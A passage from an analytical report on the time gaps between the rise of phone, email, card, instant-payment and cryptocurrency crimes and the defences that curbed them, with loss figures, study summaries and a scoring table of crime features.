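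In June 2014 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published police figures for the six months before and after Apple's change. Thefts of Apple phones fell by 24% in London, and robberies of iPhones fell by 38% in San Francisco. Most Samsung phones had no comparable lock yet, and over the same months the figures for them rose by 3% in London and 12% in San Francisco. The Samsung figures are a useful comparison because better policing or a change of season should have affected both brands.

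Samsung thefts are not a perfect control. The counts aren't adjusted for how many people owned each brand, and Samsung was selling more phones, so its thefts might have risen anyway. If thieves switched from iPhones to Samsungs, the comparison would also exaggerate the lock's overall effect, since some of the crime had only moved. Schneiderman was campaigning for these locks and had an interest in the result. Consumer Reports estimated that smartphone thefts also fell across the United States, from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. Other kinds of theft were declining in both countries, so the lock can't explain all of the decline, but without it, a sharp fall for the protected brand alone is hard to explain.

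The improvement didn't last everywhere. The Metropolitan Police recorded about 81,000 phone thefts in London in 2024 and about 71,000 in 2025. In October 2025 the force said it had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. The lock lowered the price of a stolen phone, but a locked phone is still worth money for its parts, and phones had meanwhile become more expensive. Some thieves also trick the owner into removing the lock, and others snatch phones while they are unlocked and in use, which gives them a chance to get into the banking apps.

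In Britain, mobile phones were released in 1985, phone theft became routine in 1995, and an effective defence arrived in 2014, the first full year of Activation Lock. That gives a misuse lag of 10 years, a defence lag of 29 years and an exposure window of 19 years. If London's recent figures mean that the lock is not an effective defence, the window is still open after 31 years.

### Spam and the filters

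The technical standard behind most email dates from 1982. The sender fills in the "from" address, as on a paper envelope, and the standard gave the receiving computer no way to check it. Sending a million messages also cost little more than sending one. In May 1978, a salesman at Digital Equipment Corporation had already sent an advertisement for computers to several hundred users of ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

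Even so, bulk mail stayed rare for more than a decade. Few people outside universities and technology firms had an email address, and the main American research network barred ordinary commercial traffic until its backbone closed in 1995. By the autumn of 1996 the internet provider America Online was in court with the bulk mailer Cyber Promotions over whether it could block the firm's messages, and the court sided with America Online.

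The first common defence, from 1997, was a shared list of computers that sent spam. Mail servers refused anything from an address on the list, and spammers moved to other addresses. Filters that read the message were harder to escape. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham popularised a method that learns from mail the user has already sorted. It estimates the probability that a message is spam from the words it contains, using Bayes' rule:

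P(spam | word) = P(word | spam) × P(spam) / P(word)

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain word appears in 20% of spam but only 0.1% of legitimate mail (invented figures). The probability that a message with that word is spam is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0005), or about 99.5%. The filter combines evidence from many words, so a spammer who misspells one of them gains little. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, though he had tested it only on his own mail.

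Spammers had to send messages in bulk, which made spam easier for large mailbox providers to detect. When thousands of people reported the same message, the provider could remove it from everyone else's inbox, which no single user could do.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned false sender information and required bulk mailers to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe, but it didn't require them to get permission first. Congress noted in the act that spam had grown from an estimated 7% of email in 2001 to more than half. Spam kept growing after the law took effect, and the security company Symantec estimated that it made up nearly 90% of email in 2010. Honest marketers complied, but criminals were already hiding their identities and sent their mail through botnets.

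Users nevertheless noticed an improvement. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American email users who called spam a big problem fell from 25% in 2003 to 18% in 2007, while the share who said it was no problem at all rose from 16% to 28%. Spammers were sending more than ever, so the filters are the most likely reason, although some people may have got used to spam. By 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox.

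### What a spam message earned

Filters made each message less likely to earn anything, but for years nobody outside the business knew how much a message earned. Chris Kanich and colleagues measured this in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated part of the system that Storm, a large botnet, used to pass instructions to infected computers, and changed some of the links in the spam it was already sending. The new links led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy that the researchers controlled. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets, then showed an error message before they could pay.

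Over 26 days, Storm sent 347.6 million of the altered pharmacy messages. Receiving mail servers accepted about a quarter of them, before any inbox filtering. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase attempt for every 12.4 million messages. The purchases would have been worth $2,732, just under $8 per million messages sent. Spammers reportedly charged about $80 per million to send mail for others, so a pharmacy paying that rate would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators probably had a direct stake in the pharmacy.

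The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet's activity, which would put its income from the campaign at roughly $7,000 a day. That figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 28 purchases, and it describes one botnet in one month. The finding that the margin was thin is more reliable. A business that earns $8 per million messages is sensitive to anything that raises its costs or interrupts its sales.

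In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues looked for the best place to interrupt spam sales. They collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion links and focused on messages selling medicines, counterfeit luxury products and pirated software. They mapped everything a sale depends on, including web addresses, servers, payment and delivery, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

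The spammers used many different companies for web addresses and servers, and could replace them quickly and cheaply. But just three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and the Caribbean, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Replacing a bank took much longer than replacing a web address, because few banks would accept such customers and each new account needed paperwork and often a deposit. The banks therefore gave defenders a way to disrupt the spam business outside the email system.

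Companies whose products the spammers were copying soon began buying goods from the websites, identifying the merchant account that took the payment and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, which could penalise the bank. Damon McCoy and colleagues tracked the results in *Priceless* (2012), using their own test purchases and sellers' forum conversations. Banks closed accounts, several sellers of pirated software shut down or lost the ability to take cards, and people who advertised for the pharmacies complained of declined payments. The sellers that survived began screening customers to catch test buyers. Brand owners had to keep complaining because a seller who lost one account could open another.

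Earlier actions against the senders themselves had mixed results. When internet providers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company used by several botnets, in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but it recovered within about four months. Symantec estimated that spam later fell from 62 billion messages a day in 2010 to 42 billion in 2011. The payment campaign can't account for most of that decline, because SpamIt, a major pharmacy programme, had closed in the autumn of 2010, and Microsoft and American marshals took down the Rustock botnet in March 2011, before most of the bank accounts closed. The campaign may well have helped keep spam from recovering as it had after McColo.

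If email's release to the general public is dated to 1995 and routine spam to 1996, the misuse lag was one year. Users reported less trouble from spam in 2007. If that counts as effective defence, the defence lag was 12 years and the exposure window was 11. If effective defence requires a lasting fall in the amount of spam, it came in 2011 and the window was 15 years. Counting from the 1982 standard would add 13 years to both the misuse lag and the defence lag.

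### Phishing and targeted fraud

Phishing is the sending of messages that appear to come from someone the recipient trusts, usually to obtain a password. Offenders used it to steal America Online accounts in the mid-1990s. By 2003 they were routinely impersonating banks and payment companies, as more people had online accounts worth emptying. Filters caught much of this too, since early phishing was also sent in bulk, but a convincing copy of a bank's message was harder to catch because it contained the same words as the real one.

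Engineers later added sender authentication in three parts to address the weakness in the 1982 standard. With SPF, first drafted in 2003, the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the list. With DKIM, standardised in 2007, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify with a key the domain's owner publishes. A message could pass either check for one domain while showing the reader another, so DMARC, announced in 2012, requires the domain that passed to match the one in the visible "from" address. It also lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

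Adoption was slow because the benefits depended on whether others adopted authentication too. A mailbox provider couldn't reject unauthenticated mail while much legitimate mail was unauthenticated, and companies saw little point in setting up authentication while their messages arrived without it. A bank could protect its own name early on, but most organisations waited. This changed in February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began to require all three measures from anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to their users. Microsoft followed for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%.

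This shows that senders complied, but not how much fraud their compliance prevented. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $70 million. The category also covers text messages and phone calls, which email authentication can't affect. Misuse was routine in 2003, so phishing has a misuse lag of 8 years from 1995. There has been no clear evidence since then of a lasting reduction in losses, so it has no defence lag yet and its exposure window has been open for about 23 years.

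Targeted email fraud avoids most of these defences. In business email compromise, an offender poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment or change the bank details on an invoice. The message may contain no link, attachment or suspicious words, and only one person receives it, so the filter can't rely on reports from other users. Authentication doesn't help if the offender has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's, because the message does come from that domain. A message from the supplier's hijacked account passes every check.

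Offenders take the trouble because one success can bring in so much money. Americans reported 21,442 cases of business email compromise to the FBI in 2024, with losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per case. At the rate measured in *Spamalytics*, about $8 per million messages, the Storm pharmacy would have had to send more than 16 billion messages to take in $129,000. Offenders keep less than the reported losses, and a few very large thefts raise the average, but even a tenth of that amount would pay for days of research on one company. A filter that blocks 99% of messages can ruin a spammer who earns so little per message, but someone who needs only one reply from a finance department can rewrite the message and try the next company.

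An offender used to have to research each company and tailor messages to it, which limited how many they could approach. AI-written phishing may loosen that limit, but losses were growing long before it. The FBI recorded losses of about $250 million in 2015 and between $2.7 billion and $3 billion in each year from 2022 to 2024. Some of the early growth reflects better reporting, as more victims learned what to call the crime, but complaints rose less than threefold while losses rose about elevenfold.

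The best defence is often a check made outside email. An employee who phones the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details can stop the fraud however convincing the message is, but each company has to adopt the habit separately. The FBI began to track business email compromise as a separate crime in 2013, which is the best available date for routine misuse, so the misuse lag, counted from 1995, is 18 years. The defence lag has no end date, and the exposure window has been open for about 13 years.

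## How long did payment and cryptocurrency crime run ahead of the defences?

Business email compromise ends in a bank transfer, so how long it stays profitable depends partly on whether anyone can stop or reverse the transfer. A bank can refuse a card payment or take the money back from the shop. An instant transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment unless the recipient agrees. Banks count their losses, so payment crime is easier to date than phone theft or spam.

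### Chip cards in Britain

The magnetic strip on a bank card holds a fixed set of details, so a thief who copies them onto a blank card has a working duplicate. British banks had cards with strips by 1972, when Lloyds opened its first Cashpoint machines. Counterfeiting remained small-scale for another 25 years. Losses then rose from about £20 million in 1997 to more than £100 million in 2000, according to APACS, the banks' payments association.

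In the replacement, chip and PIN, the chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for every payment, much as mobile phones did for every call once carriers introduced authentication. The PIN stops a thief who has the real card. The system started on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops on 14 February 2006, according to *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, a news bulletin from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

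The losses below, in millions of pounds, come mainly from Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK*, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. Remote purchases are those made online, by phone or by post.

| Year | Counterfeit | Lost or stolen | Remote purchases | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 130 | 114 | 151 | 504 |
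| 2008 | 170 | 54 | 328 | 610 |
| 2010 | 48 | 44 | 227 | 365 |
| 2018 | 16 | 95 | 506 | 671 |
| 2025 | 5 | 110 | 424 | 595 |

Losses on lost and stolen cards had halved by 2008, but counterfeiting dipped for two years and then rose above its old level. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) give two reasons for the rise. Customers now typed their PINs into shop terminals, which gave criminals many more places to steal them. The new cards also kept a magnetic strip for use abroad, where criminals could withdraw cash with a copy of the strip and a stolen PIN. Fraud abroad on British cards nearly doubled in the two years to 2008 (The Global Treasurer, *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, 2009).

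Counterfeit losses then fell by more than half in 2009. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* relays the industry's explanation that enough foreign shops and cash machines had installed chip readers by then. The defence British banks had paid for depended on banks in other countries adopting it too.

Light Blue Touchpaper also notes that these figures leave out losses the banks refused to refund. Banks often argued that a customer must have been careless if bank records showed that the correct PIN had been entered, although researchers had found ways to fool the terminals. Some of the recorded fall may therefore have come from banks shifting losses to customers, but that could hardly explain a 97% drop between 2008 and 2025.

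Counterfeiting had a misuse lag of 28 years (1972 to 2000) and a defence lag of 37 years (1972 to 2009), leaving an exposure window of 9 years. Protection for stolen cards has since weakened. Losses from stolen cards are almost back to their 2004 level before adjusting for inflation, and contactless payments, which usually need no PIN, accounted for £46.8 million of fraud in 2025.

### Card fraud online

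A card's chip does not protect payments where the shop never sees the card. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports that remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. APACS said the new cards had forced fraudsters online.

On the same figures, displaced criminals recovered at most 38% of what they had lost, since remote fraud grew by £20.4 million while all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Some of the growth in remote fraud would have happened without displacement. Remote fraud rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, but online shopping grew by 524%, as Electronic Payments International reported.

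Banks responded by asking online shoppers for a password, and remote losses fell by about a third between 2008 and 2011. But the banks also changed their terms at the same time to make customers responsible for payments that used the password, so some of the fall was probably not real, according to Light Blue Touchpaper. Losses later rose to a record in 2018.

One-time passcodes, which a bank sends to the customer's phone, had a clearer effect. UK Finance reports that the average loss per card in remote fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. But the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million over the same years, because offenders learned to talk customers into revealing the codes. Total losses hardly changed. If online card shopping dates from 1995 and its routine abuse from 2001, when remote losses were about £96 million, the misuse lag is 6 years. The defence lag for remote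 fraud can't be calculated yet, and the exposure window has been open for 25 years.

### The late American switch

American card networks gave shops until October 2015 to install chip readers. After that, a shop without one had to bear the cost of counterfeit fraud that a chip would have prevented. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person card spending in 2015 to nearly 90% by 2022 for credit and ordinary debit cards.

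The first US results resembled Britain's. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, surveyed the card networks and found that in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud fell, but two years of data can't show how much of that growth came from fraudsters moving online and how much was already under way.

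Sources disagree about what happened next. Visa (2019) announced that counterfeit fraud was 62% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 across all American shops, and 87% lower in those that had upgraded. Hayashi calculated that counterfeit losses on debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard were 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021.

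Visa compared dollar losses in two months and included credit cards, and its date falls between a low point and a high point in Hayashi's series. These differences may explain part of the gap between their results. Visa was also promoting chip cards. Hayashi's series covers a longer period, so it is the better guide to whether the improvement lasted. She suggests that criminals were copying magnetic strips again and making cards with deliberately damaged chips so that terminals would read the strip instead. Fuel stations had until October 2020 to upgrade.

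The United States also mostly left out the PIN. In 2015, fraud took 4.0 cents per $100 of in-person payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, and 12.8 cents per $100 of in-person payments made without one, according to Gerdes and colleagues. The Kansas City Fed put all in-person debit fraud on the Visa-type networks at 14.2 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 0.7 cents for cards in the European Economic Area.

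None of these sources says when routine counterfeiting began in America. If the British dates roughly apply, the misuse lag was again 28 years, and the exposure window had been open for 23 years by 2023, when debit cards on these networks still had no effective defence.

### Mobile money and SIM swapping

The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007. Customers hand cash to a local agent, who credits their phone account, and they send money by text message. Many had sent cash home with bus drivers, so the service removed some risks of theft. It also capped each payment from the start, which limited what a thief could take.

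Fraudsters mostly deceived people rather than attacking the software. Typically, they sent a text message that looked like a payment notice, then called to say they had sent the money by mistake and wanted it back. By about 2012, consultants and phone companies were compiling lists of such schemes. Kenya made users register their SIM cards, and Safaricom later began to show the recipient's name before a customer confirmed a payment. The name check helps a customer who has mistyped a number, but not one who believes the caller's story.

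These dates give M-Pesa a misuse lag of about 5 years. No public series of losses shows when, or whether, the defences reduced fraud, so no defence lag can be calculated and the exposure window is best treated as still open after 14 years.

Banks began texting security codes to customers in the mid-2000s, and email and cryptocurrency companies later did the same. Control of a phone number could then help someone get into the owner's accounts. In SIM-swap fraud, an offender persuades or bribes a phone company's staff to move the victim's number to a SIM card the offender controls, and then receives the victim's codes. Phone companies had designed their checks to help customers who had lost a phone, at a time when a number was useful for little more than calls.

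Kevin Lee and colleagues tested these checks in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). They opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers, then asked to move each number to a new SIM card while pretending to know little about the account. They succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts. By then organised groups were stealing millions of dollars in cryptocurrency through SIM swaps, and American police had made the first prominent arrests in 2018.

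SIM-swap losses reported to the FBI rose from $68 million in 2021 to $73 million in 2022, then fell to $49 million in 2023 and $26 million in 2024. Stricter checks by carriers and the move from texted codes to authentication apps probably both helped. New federal rules came too late to have started the decline. If we date the release of texted codes to 2005, routine misuse to 2018 and effective defence to 2024, the misuse lag was 13 years, the defence lag 19 years and the exposure window 6 years.

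That result may apply only to the United States. The British fraud-prevention body Cifas recorded nearly 3,000 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024, about ten times as many as in 2023.

### Instant transfers and push payment fraud

Britain's banks launched Faster Payments in May 2008, which cut the time for an ordinary transfer from days to seconds. The delay had given victims and banks a chance to notice a fraud. With an instant transfer, the offender can move the money through several accounts before the victim becomes suspicious.

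In authorised push payment fraud, the offender tricks the victim into sending money, for example by posing as the victim's bank and warning that the account is unsafe, or by advertising an investment that doesn't exist. Passwords and passcodes offer no protection because the real customer enters them. For years banks also had no general duty to refund victims, because the banks had followed their customers' instructions. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint to the regulator in September 2016. The industry's first annual count showed losses of £236 million in 2017.

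Criminals can start misusing a new payment system within a year. Brazil's central bank launched the instant payment system Pix in November 2020 and capped night-time transfers less than a year later, after robbers began forcing people to send money from their phones.

British banks first tried a voluntary refund code in 2019 and a check of the recipient's name from 2020. The name check is suited to cases where the victim means to pay a known company but the offender substitutes another account. UK Finance reports that such cases fell from over half of push payment losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses grew in frauds where the victim believes the recipient is genuine, such as investment and romance scams.

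A mandatory rule followed in October 2024, requiring banks to refund eligible victims up to £85,000, with half paid by the bank that received the money. Sharing the cost this way gave banks a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which offenders use to collect and move stolen money. The regulator then commissioned an evaluation.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the rule's first year with 2023, using data from companies that handle 95% of Faster Payments. After seasonal adjustment, the value of scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Frontier put the companies' extra costs at £44–56 million a year, less than the fall in fraud.

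Every bank came under the rule on the same day, so there was no control group. To judge whether the rule caused the fall, Frontier looked at which companies improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at best. This fits with the rule having worked, because the worst performers suddenly had the most to pay. But companies with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next even without a new rule. Interviews provide separate support, with one company calling the rule the main reason for its investment, which included new detection models and delays on risky payments.

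UK Finance reports that push payment losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, which seems to contradict the evaluation. The main difference is that UK Finance counts a scam on the date the bank closes the case, while Frontier uses the date of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many cases closed in 2025 began before the rule. Without investment scams, the losses UK Finance reports still didn't fall, at £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, but these totals include businesses and payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover.

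Frontier, by contrast, counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make its figures comparable. Its results therefore don't yet show whether the rule has reduced the slow investment scams that now cause the largest losses.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That percentage is higher than Frontier's because it excludes claims the rule doesn't cover. Refunds don't take the money from offenders, so they aren't evidence of less crime. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

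Counting from 2008, the misuse lag was 8 years. If Frontier's fall is real and lasts, the defence lag was 16 years and the exposure window was 8 years. If the investment scams offset that fall, the window has been open for 10 years.

### Bitcoin, Silk Road and ransomware

Bitcoin appeared in January 2009. It lets people send money without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a public record, called a blockchain, of every payment. Users appear in it only as addresses, long strings of characters that anyone can create as many of as they like.

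Silk Road, a website for illegal drugs, opened in early 2011. Buyers reached it through Tor, software that hides a user's location, and paid in bitcoin. Nicolas Christin estimated in *Traveling the Silk Road* (2013) that its sellers took in about $1.2 million a month in the first half of 2012. Bitcoin then had few other uses, which may be why its misuse became routine so early.

Butler's *Cyber 9/11 Will Not Take Place* found that offenders cared more about finality, meaning that nobody can undo a payment, than about anonymity. He examined 16,405 posts from underground forums, where sellers complained about PayPal reversing payments. PayPal came up in 3,325 posts, while "anonymous" appeared in 776 and "anonymity" in 396. Word counts are crude evidence, and Butler relied mainly on his reading of the posts. But he had chosen the posts partly by searching for words such as "police" and "Monero",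 a currency designed for privacy, which should have turned up more posts about anonymity.

Bitcoin payments also suited extortion because they can't be reversed. Earlier ransomware gangs had often collected ransoms through prepaid vouchers, which limited the amounts they could take. CryptoLocker, which spread from September 2013, accepted bitcoin and showed that a gang could collect large ransoms from strangers around the world.

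The FBI closed Silk Road, a darknet market, in October 2013. Soska and Christin followed 16 darknet markets in a 2015 study and found that trade soon recovered and then grew, as sellers moved to Silk Road's competitors. Later closures had similar results, and darknet markets still received about $2 billion in 2024, according to Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing software. The misuse lag for darknet markets was 3 years, from 2009 to 2012. Their defence lag can't be measured yet because the exposure window is still open after 14 years.

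### How investigators trace a payment

Bitcoin's public record omits names but keeps every payment permanently. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues showed how to use this record, in four steps, to group addresses and identify some of their owners.

1. **Find addresses that spend together.** Suppose one address holds 3 bitcoins and another holds 4, and a single payment of 6 draws on both. The payer needed the secret keys to both addresses, so they probably belong to the same person.
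2. **Find the change.** The payment uses up all 7 bitcoins, and the remaining 1 usually goes to a new address that the payer controls. That address joins the group.
3. **Put a name to a group.** An investigator buys something from a known service or deposits money with it, and sees which address receives the payment. The whole group then probably belongs to that service. Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 such transactions.
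4. **Follow the money to a company that knows its customers.** This is usually an exchange, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Police can then ask the exchange who owns the account.

The first two steps are inferences and can fail. Some services combine many people's payments into one transaction, so addresses spending together have different owners. Others pool deposits and pay out different coins. Monero hides addresses and amounts. An early mistake spreads, because a wrongly joined address can attach a stranger's entire history to a suspect.

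Tracing therefore works best when it leads to a control point, such as an exchange that knows who its customers are. It didn't help much while exchanges didn't check. The United States told exchanges in 2013 that its money-laundering rules applied to them, and in 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, an international standard-setter, extended its rules to cryptocurrency companies worldwide. One of these rules requires companies to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer. By 2025, 99 jurisdictions had passed laws to apply that rule or were doing so, but offenders could still use exchanges elsewhere.

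Police can also seize the money if they obtain the secret key or if a company holds the funds for the offender. American investigators recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline paid as a ransom in 2021. In October 2025, prosecutors sought forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth $15 billion, which they linked to scam compounds in Cambodia.

Ransomware offers the strongest evidence that a defence worked. Chainalysis estimates that payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. Tracing explains only part of the fall, because better backups meant that fewer victims had to pay and police had broken up leading gangs. The estimates also tend to rise later as analysts identify more addresses. If the fall lasts, ransomware payments have a misuse lag of 4 years and a defence lag of 15, both counted from Bitcoin's release, which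 gives an exposure window of 11 years.

Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency investment scams rose from $907 million in 2021 to $5.8 billion in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2025. If we count 2021 as the start of routine misuse, the misuse lag was 12 years and the exposure window has been open for 5. Thieves also took about $3.4 billion from cryptocurrency companies and users in 2025, nearly half of it in one attack on the exchange Bybit that the FBI attributed to North Korea.

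### How much Bitcoin use was criminal?

*Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin* (Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš, 2019) concluded that 46% of Bitcoin transactions involved illegal activity. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) put illegal payments, scams and gambling together at less than 3% of volume. People have used the first figure to argue that Bitcoin is mainly a criminal tool and the second to argue that crime is a minor part of its use.

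Much of the difference arises because the figures are percentages of different things. Foley and colleagues counted transactions, so a small drug purchase counted as much as a million-dollar transfer. When they measured the same suspected users' payments by value, the illegal share was about 23%.

Makarov and Schoar first removed transfers with no economic meaning, such as change returning to the payer or people moving coins between their own addresses. These made up about 90% of the recorded volume. Exchanges accounted for 75% of what remained, mostly because of trading and speculation. The table applies these proportions to an imaginary 1,000 bitcoins of recorded volume, of which 3 are illegal.

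| Compared with | Bitcoins | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the blockchain | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Real payments, including exchanges | 100 | 3% |
| Real payments, excluding exchanges | 25 | 12% |

The amount of crime is the same in each row. Someone estimating what share of Bitcoin purchases is illegal has reason to exclude exchange trading, while a regulator who wants to know how most of the money is used should include it.

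The two teams also identified crime differently. Foley and colleagues started from known offenders and inferred other probable offenders from trading patterns, which may have included innocent people. Makarov and Schoar counted money flowing to services they could identify, so they missed crime that nobody had labelled. The studies covered different periods too, with the first ending in April 2017, before a wave of speculation increased the legal total.

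Neither percentage is a good measure of a defence. If legal trade doubles, the criminal share falls even if the number of victims stays the same. Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses received a record $154 billion in 2025, but this was less than 1% of the volume it could attribute. Most of the increase came from states and companies under sanctions, so the dollar total is also a poor measure of harm to the public.

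### Did defenders close the windows or move the crime?

British card fraud cost £504 million in 2004 and £595 million in 2025. Offenders found other methods over that period, but losses fell from 0.14% of spending to 0.057%. The share of spending is a fairer measure of the defenders' record because there were far more payments to attack.

The reimbursement rule allows a rougher estimate of how much fraud was displaced. Frontier found that push payment losses on transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that £39 million increase was displaced fraud, it would offset just over half of the £73 million fall. Which? (2026) also points to a sharp rise in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million,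 but they were rising before the rule, and most are already in Frontier's total.

Displacement has been most complete where offenders could keep their customers and change only the venue. Darknet sellers, for example, could open a shop on another market within days. By contrast, a counterfeiter whose cards stopped working had to learn online fraud, and a thief who can no longer use a stolen password has to persuade its owner to send the money. UK Finance counted an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam in 2025, usually small at first while the offender built trust.

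Persuasion of this kind has become more common as technical defences have improved. Between 2020 and 2025, British losses to fraudulent payments that customers hadn't authorised fell by £80 million, while losses to payments that customers were tricked into authorising rose by £156 million. Payment companies have become better at recognising impostors than at recognising customers whom impostors have deceived. Some of the increase comes from new victims online, so these figures don't measure how much fraud shifted from one type to the other.

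## What predicts the length of the gap?

Exposure windows for phone, email and payment crime range from 6 years for SIM swapping in the United States to 25 years so far for online card fraud in Britain. Six features of a crime might explain the difference. The value of what offenders take, the skill they need and how easily they can cash out should mostly affect how soon misuse becomes routine. Who bears the loss, whether a control point exists and how fast old equipment is replaced should mostly affect how soon a defence works.

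Each feature gets a score from 0 to 2, where 2 always favours the offender.

| Feature | 0 means | 2 means |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A typical offence brings in pennies | It brings in thousands |
| Skill | Offenders must build their own tools | A beginner can do it or buy the tools |
| Cash-out | No reliable way to turn the take into money | The take is money, or sells at once |
| Loss | Falls on an organisation that could protect many victims | Falls on people who can do little |
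| Control point | A few organisations handle nearly every offence | No such place exists |
| Renewal | Defenders can install the defence centrally | Most users must first replace or set up equipment |

These scores are rough judgements made with the outcomes already known, which makes it easy to see a pattern that isn't there. American card counterfeiting is missing because its date of routine misuse is borrowed from Britain. Lags and windows are in years, and a plus sign marks a window that is still open.

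| Crime | Misuse lag | Defence lag | Window | Value | Skill | Cash-out | Loss | Control point | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone cloning (US) | 7 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Handset theft (UK) | 10 | 29 | 19 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spam | 1 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phishing | 8 | none yet | 23+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Business email compromise | 18 | none yet | 13+ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
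| Counterfeit cards (UK) | 28 | 37 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Online card fraud (UK) | 6 | none yet | 25+ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M-Pesa fraud | 5 | none yet | 14+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SIM swapping (US) | 13 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Push payment fraud (UK) | 8 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Darknet markets | 3 | none yet | 14+ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ransomware | 4 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
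| Cryptocurrency investment scams | 12 | none yet | 5+ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### How soon offenders start

The five crimes that bring in thousands took a median of 12 years to become routine, compared with 6.5 years for the other eight. Spam earned almost nothing per message and took one year. The most lucrative frauds may have become routine only once people kept large sums within reach of a phone or web browser. Phone theft best supports the opposite expectation, that valuable targets should attract offenders sooner because a bigger prize justifies more effort and risk. Thefts of iPhones fell after Activation Lock cut their resale price.

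Skill should matter because a crime that only experts can commit stays rare until someone sells the tools. Phone cloning followed this path, starting as a hobby and becoming a trade. In the table, the six crimes that need the least skill have a median misuse lag of 5.5 years, compared with 8 years for the other seven. SIM swapping fits this pattern poorly because it was easy long before a stolen phone number gave access to accounts worth stealing from.

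Ransomware is the best evidence that easy cash-out shortens the misuse lag, since gangs could lock files long before they could collect large ransoms from strangers. The strongest evidence against this is card counterfeiting, which took 28 years to become a large crime in Britain even though offenders could use the cards to withdraw banknotes from cash machines. The median misuse lag is 7 years for the crimes with the easiest cash-out and 8 years for the rest, which is no real difference.

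### How soon defenders stop them

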